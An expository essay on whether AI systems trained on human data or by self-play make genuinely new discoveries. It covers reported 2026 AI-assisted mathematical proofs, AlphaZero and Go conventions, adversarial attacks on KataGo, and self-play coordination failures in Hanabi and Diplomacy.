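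In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of 20! terms, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A standard method computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. The proofs show that no comparable method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

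In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, along with a generalisation to a family of related functions. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all have real part ½, and it bears on how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the count of primes up to x stray from its expected value by roughly x<sup>0.6</sup>, which is a million when x is 10<sup>10</sup>. If all these zeros have real part ½, the error is closer to √x, or 100,000.

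Little is public about how the companies trained these systems. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says only that Alpöge used "an internal AI model". But Claude and OpenAI's models are language models, and developers probably still build them as Karpathy described, by training first on human text and then with reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or draws out ones that the text had already provided is a separate dispute. Either way, all of the year's best evidence of machine discovery comes from systems trained on human text.

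### New ideas or old ones combined?

A system can prove a famous conjecture without a new concept, so finding out whether these systems had any requires looking at their methods. Mathematicians have started to do this publicly for several of the year's results.

One example is the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n, and in May an OpenAI model disproved this. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers said that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get the credit for the solution itself.

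Two results about fluids follow a similar pattern. Both concern whether a smooth flow can become infinitely violent in a finite time. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to show that it can in several models of fluids, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that they had extended an approach developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The approach adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the slower motion amplify them until they dominate the flow, then repeats this with finer ripples. The earlier work had needed a rougher force.

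In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster dealt with the case of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of a viscous fluid, in which no outside force acts. Tao describes their strategy as one of the approaches that experts expected to work. The strategy is to build an approximate solution by computer that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. In both cases, people had drawn up the plan, and AI helped carry it out where they had got stuck.

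The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well:

1. The estimate shows that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below about √x throughout very long ranges of x.
2. A zero with real part above ½ would force the sum over this limit somewhere, so there are no such zeros.
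3. The zeros are symmetric about ½, so there are none below ½ either.

The estimate uses tools that number theorists already had. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought that the estimate used most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

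The overall plan also builds on earlier human work. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. He constructed a function that vanishes many times over at every point he wanted to count. A function of limited complexity can vanish only so often, so there can't be too many points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over. Alpöge looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and credits Claude with proposing to chain about √x of them together. For primes up to a million, that means about a thousand lifts.

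If any step in the proof is a new idea, the use of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros is a good candidate. Williams recalls that Terence Tao told Patel in March that the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked. The use of theta lifts might be such a connection, but Williams thinks it is too early to tell because the proof is so long and rough. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

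What mathematicians have reported so far fits "known techniques in a new combination" better than "new concepts". Sutton could take this as a sign of human bias, since systems trained on human mathematics seem to extend human approaches. But people may have favoured those approaches because they were the most promising, in which case a system without human data would have ended up using them too. Telling the two explanations apart would require a system trained without human data that could prove theorems of comparable difficulty.

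The Riemann proof also had a human guide. Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine that the proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. Torres notes that most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt each. An expert guide is therefore not always necessary, but somebody still chose the problem in each prompt.

### Is a proof only exploration?

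Those who think self-play only explores the space fixed by the rules can say the same about proofs. Lean determines which steps are valid, just as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 17 million lines of the proof rest on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude and Alpöge added no axioms of their own. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been.

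A short program could in principle play Go perfectly, given enough time, but no program could solve mathematics in the same way, even with unlimited time. A program could list all valid proofs in order of length and eventually reach a proof of every provable statement, but it would search forever for a proof of a statement that has none. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a statement has a proof.

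Still, every proof that anyone finds is somewhere on that list, so the comparison with Go has some force. The trouble is that it applies equally to most of the human mathematics that changed its field. Take the square root of minus one, which du Sautoy counts as a transformation. Mathematicians can now define a complex number as a pair of ordinary numbers, with this rule for multiplication:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

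By this rule, (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0), and (−1, 0) represents −1. A square root of −1, which many people had thought impossible, can therefore be defined without adding a new axiom.

Definitions let people with limited time think about things that the axioms already allowed but that were out of reach. In principle a definition adds nothing, because one can always replace the new term with its meaning. But if each new definition uses the previous one twice, spelling out a term that sits on top of 30 such layers takes more than a billion copies of the original expression, which nobody could work with. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero's network.

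Axioms can also come after the mathematics they support. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) opens with the philosopher Howard Stein's description of the nineteenth century as "a second birth" of the subject. Mathematicians agreed on the standard axioms of set theory only in the twentieth century, and they chose them largely to accommodate the mathematics they already had. If a transformation requires a change of axioms, the second birth would count as mostly exploration.

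Fixed axioms therefore don't prevent a machine from transforming mathematics, and Lean lets a system introduce any number of new definitions. Whether these transform the field depends on whether other mathematicians take them up. Tao (2026) warned in September, before the fluid results came out, that AI might solve the Navier–Stokes problem in a way that spoils it as a source of further advances. The answer has little practical use, since engineers already simulate fluids well. Much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would have needed to solve it, and a proof that nobody can read might not convey any of them.

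*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37. That move changed Go only after players had studied it, and mathematicians have barely begun to study the proof. Rubinstein used AI tools to write a 265-page guide within two days, but the guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's account and a simplification by Sernau, but it also leaves out the proof of the key arithmetic bound. If number theorists find that this bound depends on an idea they can define, name and use on other problems, then a machine that learned from human mathematics will, without changing any axioms, have helped to change how people do mathematics.

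## Which rules and conventions self-play overturned in Go and chess

Self-play overturned several long-held beliefs about good play in Go and chess, but it did not change the rules of either game. Seeing this in the evidence requires separating a game's rules from the habits of strong players.

### Rules that define a game and habits of good play

A constitutive rule makes an activity what it is, an idea philosophers usually trace to John Rawls and John Searle. The rule that bishops move diagonally is constitutive of chess, so someone who slides a bishop straight ahead is no longer playing chess. A strategic convention is a habit or maxim of good play, such as moving the king to safety early. A player who ignores it may lose but is still playing chess.

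Programmers have sometimes turned a convention into a rule for their programs. In Go, an eye is an empty point that a group of stones surrounds, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture. Filling one's own eye is legal but usually disastrous, so earlier Go programs excluded such moves. Silver and colleagues dropped the exclusion for AlphaGo Zero, which had to learn from its own games that these moves were bad.

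When Go players call a corner sequence joseki, or standard, they express a belief that its result is balanced. That belief can be false, so self-play can overturn it. Joseki differ in this way from conventions as the philosopher David Lewis defined them, which solve coordination problems, where people mainly need to do the same as one another. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right as long as everyone does it, so no amount of practice could show that one side was a mistake. Go players are opponents, and if a corner sequence leaves one of them slightly worse off, that player gains by abandoning it, whatever everyone else does.

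### Three habits that Go programs broke

Most of the best-known changes in Go concern corners and edges.

| What programs do | What players had learned |
|---|---|
| Invade a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game | Wait, because the invasion gives the opponent a wall while the board is still empty |
| Leave a corner sequence before its last moves | Finish the sequence, because only the whole of it is balanced |
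| Crawl along the second line | "The second line is the route to defeat" |

Players score in Go by surrounding empty points, and corners take the fewest stones to surround because the edges of the board already close off two sides. A player often claims a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges. In a three-three invasion, the opponent places a stone diagonally inside it, on the 3-3 point. The first player can't easily capture the invading stone, so they block it on one side. Both players then add stones along the boundary between them. The invader ends up with a small, safe territory in the corner, while the other player has a wall of stones facing the middle of the board.

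In Go, a player who invades a corner takes certain points now, while the opponent gets a wall that provides influence later. Players used to think the wall was worth more when most of the board was empty, since it would help in fights all over the board. The programs' early invasions imply that players had overrated the wall.

Halina lists the three-three invasion among moves that professionals found unconventional, while Silver and colleagues describe it as common in professional play. Both can be right, because the sequence was old but playing it so early was new.

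Go players are warned against crawling along the second line because it gains little territory. Each stone in a row on the second line closes off one empty point between itself and the edge, compared with two on the third line. A player who crawls for six moves gains about six points, while the opponent, who answers each move from above, gets a wall of six stones. In the giant crawl, a joseki that players credit to AlphaGo, one player accepts this exchange anyway.

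Leaving a corner early makes sense whenever a bigger move is available elsewhere. Suppose the last move of a corner sequence is worth 8 points to whoever plays it, and the best move elsewhere is worth 12. A player who finishes the corner out of habit gains 8 and lets the opponent take 12. Playing elsewhere first reverses those numbers.

Halina's examples come from AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, so they don't show that a program without human data would overturn the same conventions. The three-three invasion is the most likely to have come from self-play alone, because AlphaGo Zero favoured it for a time during training.

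### What AlphaGo Zero rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go. Silver and colleagues identify five joseki from professional play that appeared at different times in its training games. AlphaGo Zero learned how to keep the initiative, how to play the endgame and how to fight a ko, a position in which the players could recapture the same point forever if the rules allowed it. It later replaced some of the human sequences it had rediscovered.

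AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in training, whereas people learn them early. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, the other extends it by one stone to escape, and the chase zigzags across the board. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone at the far side. A beginner can learn the pattern in minutes and then follow it by eye. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero's network combined information only from neighbouring points, so information needed many layers to cross the board, which is probably part of the reason it learned ladders late.

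Human players also seem to have been moving slowly towards the same style of play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares human moves from the past 300 years with the moves a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose in the same positions. The moves matched more often in more recent games, and the match rate rose steeply after such programs became public in 2017. Copying could explain the steep rise but not the centuries of convergence before it, when Go players were correcting their own mistakes much more slowly than self-play did.

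### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether a network that had never seen a human game nevertheless contained human ideas about chess. They used a method called probing:

1. Choose a concept that a computer can calculate for any position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.
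2. Record the network's internal numbers while it processes many positions.
3. Find a weighted sum of a small share of those numbers that predicts the concept.
4. Test the prediction on new positions.

For concepts with a range of values, a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The probes scored above 0.75 on one of the most complex concepts, the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a chess program whose formula reflects human knowledge. They also worked well for threats of checkmate, but poorly for some concepts involving pawns.

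A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may instead detect something that tends to accompany the concept.

The evidence about piece values is more direct, because it concerns the network's own estimates of how good a position is. Researchers predicted these estimates from the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the weight of each piece had settled close to its value in chess textbooks, which nobody had given AlphaZero.

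AlphaZero also learned in a recognisable order. The number and value of the pieces began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility after about 32,000. Before seeing the measurements, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached similar conclusions from games between versions of AlphaZero at different stages. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it had learned what the pieces were worth, and that the version at 64,000 was mainly better at evaluating attacks on the king.

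The history of its openings was very different from the human one. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy, where p is the share of games or probability that goes to each move:

entropy = −(sum over all moves of p × log₂ p)

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular moves that would be just as varied.

| | Entropy at first | As varied as | Entropy later | As varied as |
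|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, over a million training steps | 4.32 bits | 20 equal moves | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 equal moves |
| Recorded human games, from 1400–1800 to the end of the 20th century | 0.33 bits | 1.3 equal moves | 1.87 bits | 3.7 equal moves |

At first, human players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they took centuries to branch out. AlphaZero started training with equal weight on all 20 legal first moves and then discarded most of them. The final figures aren't directly comparable, because random noise in AlphaZero's training games kept some weight on every move, and only 135 of the human games date from before 1800. Still, human openings became more varied while AlphaZero's became less so, and both ended up favouring many of the same moves.

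The Berlin defence, a reply to one of the oldest chess openings, shows that a convention can be partly accidental, even in a program that taught itself. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black than the usual reply, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two runs came to prefer the Berlin and two the usual reply, each giving its preferred move a probability of more than 85%. The two replies are about equally good, so chance seems to have decided which one each run adopted.

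### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has chess ideas that people lack, people should be able to learn some of them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

To find candidate concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that were stronger along the chosen line, or weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for the pattern better than human games did. According to the 2025 version of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer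 in AlphaZero*, the teaching requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

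| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had only four players, so it is a proof of concept. The players may also have learned from the first round to expect strange moves, which would help on any later puzzle. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

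In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This apparently pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth about nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop together worth six and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced.

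Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen, so the novelty lay in how AlphaZero combined these ideas and where it applied them. Schut and colleagues contrast its play with three "golden rules" of the opening: control the centre, develop the pieces and bring the king to safety. AlphaZero gave less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and the king's safety, and more to space and active pieces. The grandmasters' habits were hard to change, and in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

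A maxim that AlphaZero ignores may still be sound for people. AlphaZero trained against an equally strong opponent and had no reason to finish quickly or avoid complications. A human player who is ahead often simplifies the position to reduce the risk of a mistake, even when another move would be slightly better with perfect play. Some human conventions may be sensible adjustments to tiredness and limited calculation, and the fact that a program that never tires does better without them doesn't refute them.

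### How professional Go changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professionals responded to the new programs. They used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. Moves became significantly better after such programs arrived. Players also more often chose moves with no precedent in the records, and these new moves became associated with better play.

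Shin and colleagues found that players also improved between moves 21 and 60. After about 20 moves, a game has nearly always reached a position that neither player has seen before, so this suggests that players had learned something more general than memorised openings from the programs.

Go players seem to have learned little from watching AlphaGo. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the gap between human and machine play barely narrowed after AlphaGo's games became public. It narrowed much more once players had open-source programs, which let them examine the machine's reasoning. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which the quality of moves began to rise after a free program appeared in early 2017, and levelled off in less than two years, two percentage points higher. Younger players improved the most.

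The most recent evidence suggests that the rapid change has ended, at least in the first few moves. Beheim analysed 118,348 human Go games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change later returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Beheim also grouped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves and found no new clusters in the AI era, though some existing ones grew.

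This is compatible with the increase in new moves, because the clusters depend mostly on the first three moves, which changed little compared with the moves that followed.

In the early 1930s, young Japanese professionals including Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen abandoned openings that players had used for centuries and tried radically different ones. By Beheim's measures, their experiments changed openings more than AlphaGo did, although most later died out and only some became standard. He argues that AlphaGo's play would have seemed revolutionary in 1916 but was not necessarily so in 2016, because people had already found many of the same openings.

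### What happens when the rules change

People have changed Go's constitutive rules as well as its conventions. In the earliest Chinese games in Beheim's collection, the rules fixed the positions of the first four stones, but Japanese players had abandoned this requirement. In the 20th century, players introduced komi, extra points for White to make up for moving second. This rule changed strategic conventions, because White no longer had to play so aggressively and Black could no longer play so defensively.

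In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in chess. With Kramnik, they selected nine small rule changes and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each. None of the variants was new, but nobody had studied them closely, because working out how to play a new game well used to take many players many years. AlphaZero could simulate decades of human play in a day.

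The table gives White's average score when AlphaZero played itself at one minute per move, counting a draw as half a point.

| Rule | An example of how play changed | White's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | – | 50.8% |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | A knight can safely go where a two-square pawn move would have attacked two knights at once | 50.3% |
| No castling in the first ten moves | Play is slower, and both sides may castle as soon as the rules allow | 50.4% |
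| Pawns can always move two squares ("torpedo") | A pawn can race from the middle of the board to become a queen in two moves | 54.0% |
| Players can capture their own pieces | A rook can take a piece of its own side to threaten the enemy king | 50.8% |

The first variant shows how a convention can depend on a rule. In ordinary chess, players learn not to put two knights where one pawn move would attack both. If pawns can't reach the attacking square in one move, that reason disappears and the knight move becomes a good one. Retraining on altered rules can therefore reveal which conventions depend on which rules. Tomašev and colleagues found that even the relative values of the pieces differed between variants.

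People chose the rules, AlphaZero worked out how to play well under them, and people then judged whether the result was attractive. When the researchers let pawns move backwards, they also had to amend the rule that makes a game a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, because players could otherwise have prolonged a game indefinitely by moving pawns back and forth. AlphaZero's reward depended on winning, so its training gave it no reason to prefer one set of rules to another. People also played one of the variants themselves. At the first tournament without castling, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner.

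In these studies, self-play overturned strategic conventions but no constitutive rules. The programs had no way to change those rules. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could choose only from the legal moves it was given in each position, so its training could never reward breaking a rule. People made the constitutive rule changes that did occur, such as those involving komi and torpedo pawns.

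## Whether self-play escapes a training distribution or makes its own

A program that learns by self-play still has a training distribution, made up of the positions in its own games. Removing human games therefore replaces one distribution with another, which the program's own policy determines. As the program learns to avoid certain moves, the positions that follow from them mostly drop out of its games. AlphaZero's chess openings narrowed in this way during training.

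This is mostly an advantage, because the program practises the positions that strong play leads to, but it learns little about other positions. Suppose a position arises only after three particular moves, each of which the program plays 1 time in 1,000. The position will come up about once in a billion games, and AlphaGo Zero's longer training run had only 29 million. If the network misjudges that position, training is unlikely to correct the error.

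Another problem is that the opponent is a copy of the program and has the same blind spots, so even when a misjudged position comes up, the opponent may not punish the mistake.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

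The adversary started from random play and played only against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first the adversary would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so the researchers began with early versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. After that, they let KataGo search for longer.

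The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while a few stray stones still kept much of KataGo's territory from counting. The researchers prevented this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary.

The new adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo judges positions. It got KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

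| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Longer searches help, but they aren't a practical defence because ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

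The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. Training it took only 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat virtually anyone. Other players later used ring attacks against KataGo and four other strong programs.

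KataGo probably acquired the weakness from its self-play games, though nobody has shown this directly. The attack that beat the final network also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. This suggests that the weakness wasn't simply left over from early training.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began launching a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues gave the adversary more training, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations.

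Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For one defence, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's usual network combines information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suggested that this taught it a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

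| Defence | Simulations per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries used rings. Another exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, beating the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

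The defences did make attacks harder. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the adversary that beat the December 2023 network 65% of the time won only 27% of games when the network ran 65,536 simulations. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since, so the figures don't show how easy its current networks are to beat.

Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, in which a program faces only an opponent that has the same strength and reasons the same way. They don't rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would do better.

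The failures fit their explanation. Each defended network could beat the attacks it had practised against but lost to variants with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, and a novice can defend against all the variants once someone has explained the attack. Adding ring positions to the training games widened the distribution, but the networks did not learn a general rule. Human games might not have helped much either, because large rings are presumably rare there too.

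### Why an equilibrium is safe against anyone

A program that had learned Go perfectly would have no such weakness. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. A player who does this will win, lose and draw equally often on average, whatever the opponent does.

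The same guarantee holds in every game of this kind. At an equilibrium, the opponent is already doing as well as possible against the player's strategy. Since the opponent's gain is the player's loss, no other opponent can make the player do worse. In a balanced game, a player with an equilibrium strategy therefore never loses on average.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds that optimal strategies in these games are interchangeable. If two programs learn different equilibria in separate training runs, both remain safe when they play each other. A program's play doesn't have to resemble anyone else's, so self-play can do without human games here.

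Ordinary self-play doesn't always find an equilibrium, though. A rock-paper-scissors program that always learns the best reply to its latest version will go from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. In theory, training against a mixture of all earlier versions solves this, but in a game as large as Go a program can only approximate an equilibrium. The adversary's results show that KataGo's approximation is poor in some positions, even though it is good enough to beat every professional.

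DeepMind's AlphaStar had to deal with such cycles when learning StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of programs in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main programs played against themselves and past members of the league, while others, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses. This gave the main programs a wider range of opponents than copies of themselves could provide.

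AlphaStar also needed human games, even though StarCraft II is zero-sum, because good strategies were hard to find by exploration. A player chooses among about 10<sup>26</sup> actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of steps. If a program that has learned to fight well with ground units builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will do worse, so training discourages aircraft. Random variation will almost never produce the long series of good decisions needed to show that aircraft are useful.

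DeepMind used human games in three ways:

- AlphaStar began by imitating the players in 971,000 recorded games.
- During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitator.
- It sometimes received an extra reward for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units.

The version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84% of human players, and the final version ranked above 99.8%. Vinyals and colleagues call the human data critical to this result. In StarCraft II, human games widened the range of strategies that self-play explored, whereas the usual worry is that they narrow it. With unlimited computing power, self-play could in principle have found the same strategies without them.

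### Partners who have to match

No amount of computing power makes self-play a reliable way to train a program to cooperate with strangers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues explain this with a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

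In self-play, the same program controls both players, so it soon settles on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. All nine are equally good, so a program from another training run may well settle on a different one. If each run is equally likely to end on any of the nine, two separately trained programs choose the same lever one time in nine.

| Strategy | Reward with its own copy | Average reward with a stranger who learned the same way |
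|---|---|---|
| Self-play: settle on a lever that pays 1 | 1 | 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11 |
| Always pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two players who both pull lever 4 are at an equilibrium, and so are two who both pull lever 7. But these equilibria aren't interchangeable, because a player from one pair and a player from the other earn nothing when they play together.

Hu and colleagues propose a change to self-play, which they call other-play. In the lever game, this means shuffling the labels on the nine equal levers separately for each player during training. An agreement to pull lever 4 then works only one time in nine. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one both players can recognise, so training leads them to choose it.

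Other-play was also tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Programs trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with programs from other runs. For example, one program used a colour hint to signal "discard your first card", while its partner treated the hint as a signal to play the second. Shuffling the colours during training raised the score with programs from other runs to 15.3, and adding an extra training task raised it to 22.1. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play one.

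Other-play uses no human data, so human examples aren't the only remedy. But it only works if some option stands out. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, strangers could average at most 0.1. In a town where everyone pulls the leftmost lever, the residents would always get 1. A newcomer can't work out this custom from the rules and rewards, and has to watch or ask the residents.

### Diplomacy with and without human games

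Diplomacy is a much richer example. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and must form temporary alliances to make progress. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they communicate only through their moves. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support works only if it exactly matches the attacker's order.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. They first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA beat top human players there, with a luck-adjusted average score of 78% over 26 games. Like KataGo, DORA was still vulnerable, and a program trained specifically to exploit it beat it 90.5% of the time.

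In the seven-player game, an equal share of the points is 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one program among six copies of another.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which builds on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a different training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run supplied the single program |
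| A program that began with human games and improved by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA wasn't simply weak, since SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots. DORA also scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a program that Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on a collection of more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). The clearest sign that each training run had developed private conventions, as in the lever game, is that DORA did poorly among programs from its own second run.

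A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for departing from human play. A program first learned to imitate people. In self-play, each player then maximised this quantity:

expected score − λ × distance from the imitator's move probabilities

The number λ controls the strength of the penalty. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the search proceeds, the probability of a move is proportional to the imitator's probability for it times e<sup>expected score/λ</sup>. Suppose people usually play one move, but another is slightly better:

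| Move | Imitator's probability | Expected score | Probability if λ = 0.1 | Probability if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80% | 0.20 | 71% | 3% |
| Better | 20% | 0.25 | 29% | 97% |

A player with the larger λ mostly follows human habit unless another move is much better, while one with the smaller λ departs from it for even a modest advantage.

The resulting program, Diplodocus, predicted the other players' moves using a range of values of λ, and chose its own moves after the first turn using a very low value. It could therefore play freely while predicting that the others would act roughly like people.

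Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average, and ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA scored 13% on average and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

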